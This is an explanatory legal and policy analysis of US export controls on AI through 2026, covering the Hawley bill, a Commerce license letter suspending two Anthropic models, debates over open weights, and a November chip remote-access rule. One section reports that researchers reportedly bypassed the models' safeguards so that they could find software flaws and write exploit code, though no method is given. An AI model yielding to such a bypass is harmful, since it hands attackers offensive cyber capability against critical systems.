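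Other American developers followed. The Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit in Seattle, released its Olmo 3 models with their training data and code in November 2025, and Nvidia began releasing its Nemotron 3 models in December. Public money supported some of this work. In August 2025, the National Science Foundation had committed $75 million, and Nvidia $77 million, to a project led by the Allen Institute to build open models for science.

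On the day the plan came out, Trump signed an order telling the Commerce Department to create the plan's program for AI export packages. In October, the department asked companies how the program should work.

### The Hawley bill

Some in Congress wanted tighter controls. Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, had introduced the *Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act of 2025* on 29 January, days after DeepSeek's R1 model alarmed investors. In *Hawley Introduces Legislation to Decouple American AI Development from Communist China*, his office said he wanted to cut China off "from American ingenuity".

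The bill would have banned importing from China, or exporting to it, any technology or intellectual property that "could be used to contribute to" AI capabilities. Intellectual property includes any copyrighted work, so on its face the ban covered machine learning textbooks. The bill had no exception for published information, fundamental research or open weights. The exclusions in the EAR would not automatically have applied, because the bill created a separate prohibition, but Commerce might have added exceptions in the implementing regulations.

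The bill would also have barred Americans from intentionally doing AI research in China or with any Chinese university, laboratory or company, and from transferring information about AI research "directly to or from" them. The EAR allows a Berkeley researcher to send a draft paper to a co-author in Beijing if they mean to publish it, but the bill would have made the collaboration itself an offense, punishable by a fine of up to $1 million for an individual and $100 million for an institution, and the loss of federal grants.

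Gupta and Reddie, both at Berkeley, argued that the export ban would make it nearly impossible to share AI work openly, because a researcher who posted code would be exporting it as soon as a Chinese organization downloaded it. The text supports their concern about the export ban, which lacks the word "directly." The research section includes that word, which gives someone who posts a paper publicly a fair defense there.

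They also found that the bill defined AI broadly enough to cover all software, and that its import ban would hurt American developers. PyTorch, the most popular library for building neural networks, includes code by engineers at Chinese organizations, and 19 percent of American AI publications have a Chinese co-author. They correctly said that the bill would overturn the protection in President Reagan's 1985 directive, although the directive allowed for restrictions set by statute.

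The import ban would also have applied to ordinary users, who could have faced up to 20 years in prison for knowingly downloading DeepSeek's model, according to 404 Media's *Senator Hawley Proposes Jail Time for People Who Download DeepSeek*. Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, told the outlet that the bill attacked "the very idea of scientific dialogue" with China about AI. TechInformed (2025) quoted Ben Brooks, a Harvard fellow who had worked for the open-model company Stability AI, as saying that the bill "would actually kill open-source".

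Hawley said in April 2025 that news about China's AI activities might help his bill, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Senator Hopes Bill to Ban AI Exports to China Will Gain Momentum* (2025). But the bill had no cosponsors, and LegiScan, which tracks legislation, records no action after the bill's referral to the Senate Judiciary Committee.

Universities also faced a threat from the SAFE Research Act, a House proposal to deny federal funding over research ties with China and some other countries. Its sponsor, Representative John Moolenaar, argued that such ties helped the Chinese military, according to the American Institute of Physics's science policy news service. In a letter opposing the proposal, the university associations AAU and APLU accepted that security required some limits, but argued that Americans gained more from collaboration in fields such as global health than they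 would from ending it. The administration's AI Action Plan also called for protection measures, agreed with allies, that would extend to "basic research and higher education". By March 2026, according to Mayer Brown's *Fundamental Research, National Security, and the Quiet Shift Facing Universities* (2026), recent government actions suggested that the protection for fundamental research might narrow for projects or collaborators that officials considered a security risk.

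## June to December 2026: the order to Anthropic and the formal repeal

On 12 June 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed a letter telling Anthropic that it needed a license before any foreign person could use two of its most capable models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. This was an "is-informed" letter, which imposes a license requirement on one company without a published rule. Commerce did not cite the AI Diffusion Rule, which had not yet been formally repealed. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the department appeared to be treating a model itself, and not just its weights or source code, as a controlled item for the first time.

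### Eighteen days

The requirement applied to foreign persons everywhere, including Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic said it could not block only foreign users at short notice, so it turned both models off for everyone.

According to press reports summarized by Mayer Brown, an American company had told senior officials that researchers had found a way around the models' safeguards. Someone who bypassed them could use the models to find unknown software flaws and write working code to exploit them. Anthropic said the letter did not explain the government's concern, but it believed officials had learned of a method for bypassing the safeguards on Fable 5. It replied that those safeguards were "substantially more effective than those of any previously deployed model", according to The Tech Outlook's *Anthropic suspends access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). That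 could be true even if someone had found a way to bypass them. A better test is how much the bypass let attackers do that they could not do with other models.

On 18 June, two Democrats and two Republicans in Congress asked Lutnick, in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), whether other public models, including open-weight ones, had the same capability, and whether the department had tested them all against one standard. They also asked whether officials had given Anthropic a chance to fix the problem before sending the letter, and what the company would have to do to get the requirement lifted.

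On 26 June, Lutnick sent a second letter. It exempted Anthropic's foreign employees, certain "trusted partners" and those partners' foreign employees from the requirement for Mythos 5. Anthropic said it could now supply that model to a group of American organizations that run and defend critical infrastructure. The second letter did not exempt anyone from the requirement for Fable 5. Commerce withdrew the remaining controls on 30 June, after Anthropic agreed to additional safeguards.

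Cody (2026) argues in *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* that the reversal showed how hard the restriction was to sustain while similar capabilities were available elsewhere. But Commerce could also say that the letter worked, since Anthropic added safeguards that gave the department less reason to keep the models offline. Judging between these accounts would require knowing how much the safeguards reduced the risk.

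### The two legal grounds

Commerce cited section 4817 of the Export Control Reform Act, the 2018 statute behind the EAR. The section directs the government to identify "emerging and foundational technologies" that are essential to national security, and Commerce to control their export. Commerce can use interim controls, such as informing a person that a license is required, which supports the use of a letter instead of a regulation. But the power covers technologies that the government has identified through an interagency process that includes public comment. In that process, officials must consider whether other countries are developing the technology, how controls would affect American development, and whether controls would limit its spread. The members of Congress asked whether Commerce had followed the process and, if not, why it thought that was allowed.

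The other ground was section 744.22(b) of the EAR. It lets BIS tell a company that it needs a license for particular exports of any item subject to the EAR if there is an unacceptable risk that the item will reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown thought the models' reported hacking abilities gave a finding of such a risk some factual basis. However, the rule concerns named countries, while the letter required a license for every foreign person in the world, including those in countries the rule does not name, such as Canada.

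The department could defend the worldwide scope on practical grounds. A Chinese intelligence officer can open an account from Canada, and Anthropic had no quick way to check anyone's nationality. Section 4817 is also not limited to a list of hostile countries. The practical argument supports a short emergency order better than a lasting policy, because it would justify a worldwide license requirement for almost any online service a foreign spy might use.

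### Whether using a model is an export

Customers use Fable 5 by sending it text over the internet and getting text back, while the weights stay on servers that Anthropic controls. Commerce nevertheless treated this access as a "release", the EAR's term for revealing technology or source code to a foreign person.

BIS had taken a different view for years. Advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 concluded that remote use of cloud software is not an export if the customer receives no technology or source code. The law firm Wiley writes in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) that, under these opinions, the foreign user must be unable to download the software and must not receive code, a license key or controlled technology. The opinions were still on the BIS website in late June, and much of the cloud industry relied on them.

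Mayer Brown found further support for the older view in the Remote Access Security Act, a bill then pending in Congress that would authorize BIS to regulate remote access to items subject to the EAR. If BIS already had that power, the bill would be unnecessary. The bill is only modest evidence, since Congress sometimes passes laws to settle doubt about whether an agency already has a power.

The definition of "technology" is a more serious problem for the government. The EAR define it as information required to develop, produce or use another item, and the letter did not identify any item for which Claude was required. The definition mentions "models", but that wording dates from 1996 or earlier and was not written with AI in mind.

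*Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, by the export lawyer Loveless (2026), sets out the case for the government, which is that export controls have always covered intangible technology and software, and that an advanced AI model is the kind of civilian and military capability they exist to govern. This explains why Commerce might be able to control a model, but not how a customer receives the model by using it.

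The government could make a better argument from the model's output. Unlike an ordinary online accounting program, a model can give its user something BIS would want to control, such as code for attacking a hospital's network. On this reasoning, Commerce would be controlling the code that the model might produce. Mayer Brown thought it possible that BIS was similarly addressing the models' offensive capabilities, not claiming authority over AI models in general. But the letter required a license for all of Fable 5's output, most of which was presumably harmless. A broad reading could require licenses for many other cloud products, and for foreign engineers who maintain AI systems.

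Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the letter, arguing among other things that Commerce had exceeded its statutory authority. The Export Control Reform Act exempts Commerce's actions under it from the usual law on judicial review of agencies, so a challenger generally has to show that the department exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution, not just that its decision was poorly reasoned. The withdrawal on 30 June left no license requirement for the court to set aside, which usually makes a case moot unless the plaintiff can show that the government is likely to do the same thing again.

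### Copies of weights and use of a model

The letter restricted almost the opposite of what the AI Diffusion Rule had. The 2025 rule covered copies of closed weights but left API access unrestricted, because BIS reasoned that a developer who kept the weights could maintain the safeguards. The reports behind the June letter suggested that users could get past the safeguards without having the weights. If the reports were right, API access was less safe than BIS had assumed in 2025.

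| | 2025 rule | June 2026 letter |
|---|---|---|
| What needed a license | Sending or showing someone the weights | Any foreign person's use of the model |
| Which models | Closed models above a threshold of training operations | Mythos 5 and Fable 5 |
| Allied companies | Mostly covered by a license exception | No exception at first |
| Foreign employees in the United States | Mostly exempt | License needed until the 26 June exemption for Mythos 5 |

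The letter could hardly have worked if Anthropic had already published the weights. Section 744.22(b) covers only items subject to the EAR, and section 4817 requires Commerce to impose its controls under the EAR. Published weights are outside the EAR, so BIS would first have had to amend section 734.7, as it did for some encryption software and for files for making guns. *The Open Weight Paradox*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, similarly complains that the 2025 rule's exclusion for published weights left most open-source development uncontrolled.

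Anthropic could obey the letter within hours because it ran the models itself. If the weights had been public, it could have taken down its own copy, but thousands of other people might have kept their copies.

The law is less clear about weights that a developer plans to publish but has not yet posted. They are still subject to the EAR unless the fundamental research exclusion applies, so BIS could send a letter before the release. The developer could answer that section 734.7 does not require anyone to ask permission before publishing. BIS could reply that posting the file exports something that was controlled until that moment. A dispute over this point would quickly raise the constitutional questions from the encryption cases.

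### The debate over licensing open weights

By the autumn, several writers were asking whether the government should license open weights at all. Khawam (2026) notes in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose control of weights once they publish them, but he thinks export controls can still work at the right "chokepoints". One possible chokepoint is the period before release, when the developer still has the only copies. Another is the supply of chips, because a developer needs many of them to train a large model and a company needs some to run one for many customers. Controls at these points don't help with a model that is already public and small enough to run on ordinary hardware.

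A license requirement before release would work best, but it would be the hardest to reconcile with free speech. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, thinks it is unclear whether weights are speech, but argues that any licensing system should include First Amendment protections anyway. This is sensible for the government, because without those protections, a court that decided weights were speech might strike down the whole system. The Supreme Court set out the basic protections in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film censorship case. The censor must decide quickly, go to court to block a film, and bear the burden of proof there.

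The June letter would have fared poorly under this standard if the First Amendment applied to it. Anthropic had no published criteria to meet and Commerce had no deadline for deciding, and the members of Congress had to ask for both. The Ninth Circuit panel in Daniel Bernstein's case had objected to similar features of the encryption rules.

The administration was meanwhile developing another form of review. Ten days before the letter, President Trump had signed Executive Order 14409, which set up voluntary cooperation between developers and the government on the release of advanced models. On 26 June another developer said that, at the government's request, it was releasing new models first to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner 2026) calls the resulting arrangement a "de facto" licensing system. As of October the administration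 had not published its framework, so outsiders could not tell which models it covered or whether it prevented developers from sharing them with foreign governments. A company might therefore feel unable to release a model without official approval, even if it needed no export license.

Some officials suggested restricting Chinese open models in retaliation for alleged distillation, which here means training a model on an American model's outputs without permission. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that sanctions were "on the table", according to the legal website Lawfare. Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other companies and organizations signed a letter against broad restrictions on open models. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* agrees that banning them would be a terrible idea, but argues that their developers should still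 have to meet requirements to reduce risk, which could include testing a model before releasing it.

Open-weight models are becoming much more popular in the United States, as Vagle notes, but US export rules cannot stop American companies from adopting Chinese ones. A company that downloads weights from China is importing them, and even the 2025 rule excluded published weights. To stop them, the government would have to use other powers, such as its rules for contractors, sanctions on the developers, or an import ban like the one in Senator Hawley's bill.

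Restricting American open weights could increase the use of Chinese ones. Just Security, a national security law site, argues that most governments, universities and startups cannot afford to build advanced models and will adapt open ones. If American developers stopped publishing theirs, these users would turn to Chinese models. The AI Action Plan encourages open models for a similar reason. In December the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, urged lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight models because they lower costs across many industries (Dille, 2026, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*).

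The argument is weaker for an American model that is clearly more dangerous than anything China has published, because withholding it would not push users toward an equally dangerous Chinese model until Chinese developers caught up.

### The November rule

Commerce can still influence Chinese models before their release by limiting the chips that developers train them on. Chinese companies had been getting around the chip controls by renting computing power in other countries. A rule to limit this, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on 19 November 2026. The Treasury Department and the National Security Council directed and wrote it, according to the bureau's press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026).

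Exporters now need a license to send advanced chips to a data center if they know it will provide a "significant" amount of computing power to companies based in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. The requirement also covers foreign subsidiaries of those companies. BIS reviews applications case by case. If a data center starts serving such customers after it has received the chips, its owner or operator must apply for a license. Data centers that were already serving them had 90 days to get one. BIS exempted commercial recommender systems, which online shops and social media companies use to suggest products or posts, because it did not consider them a comparable threat.

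"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its calculations. Nvidia's H100 chip scores about 15,800, so the limit is roughly 760 H100s. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s, which have the same score, so together they would have been about 2.7 times the limit. Splitting the work between sites would not necessarily avoid the requirement, because data centers networked as a unit count together, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

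The November rule has a firmer legal basis than the June letter. It requires a license for the chips, which are plainly subject to the EAR, and makes that license depend on who will use them remotely. BIS therefore did not have to say that remote use is itself an export. Wiley concludes that the rule narrows the older position on cloud services but does not entirely overturn it.

BIS also added a license requirement for advanced chips going to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, where it saw a high risk of diversion. Companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if the exporter meets reporting requirements.

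The same rule formally repealed most of the AI Diffusion Rule, which had remained legally in effect but unenforced. Morrison Foerster reports that BIS removed ECCN 4E091, the entry for closed model weights, along with several license exceptions. BIS kept a license exception for chip manufacturing and the worldwide reach of its controls on foreign-made advanced chips. BIS's summary of the new rule lists no replacement for the control on weights.

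Unpublished weights are therefore back to roughly where they were in 2024. The table gives the usual position in December 2026.

| Export | License needed? |
|---|---|
| Papers, code or weights that anyone may download and pass on | No, outside the encryption and firearm exceptions |
| Private weights or a secret training method, sent to an ordinary foreign company | Usually no |
| The same items, sent to an embargoed country, a sanctioned party or a foreign military intelligence service | Usually yes |
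| A foreign customer's use of a model on American servers | No, under BIS's published opinions |
| Advanced chips for a data center that rents more than the limit to Chinese companies | Yes |

An American lab could in principle send its best private weights to an ordinary commercial company in China without a license, though it would need a license to send the chips to run them. No lab has an obvious commercial reason to do so, and BIS could still intervene with another is-informed letter. Mayer Brown suggested that BIS could take a more predictable approach by defining the models of concern in technical terms and publishing a control under ECCN 0Y521, a temporary category for items not yet on the control list. Other developers would then know in advance whether their models were covered.
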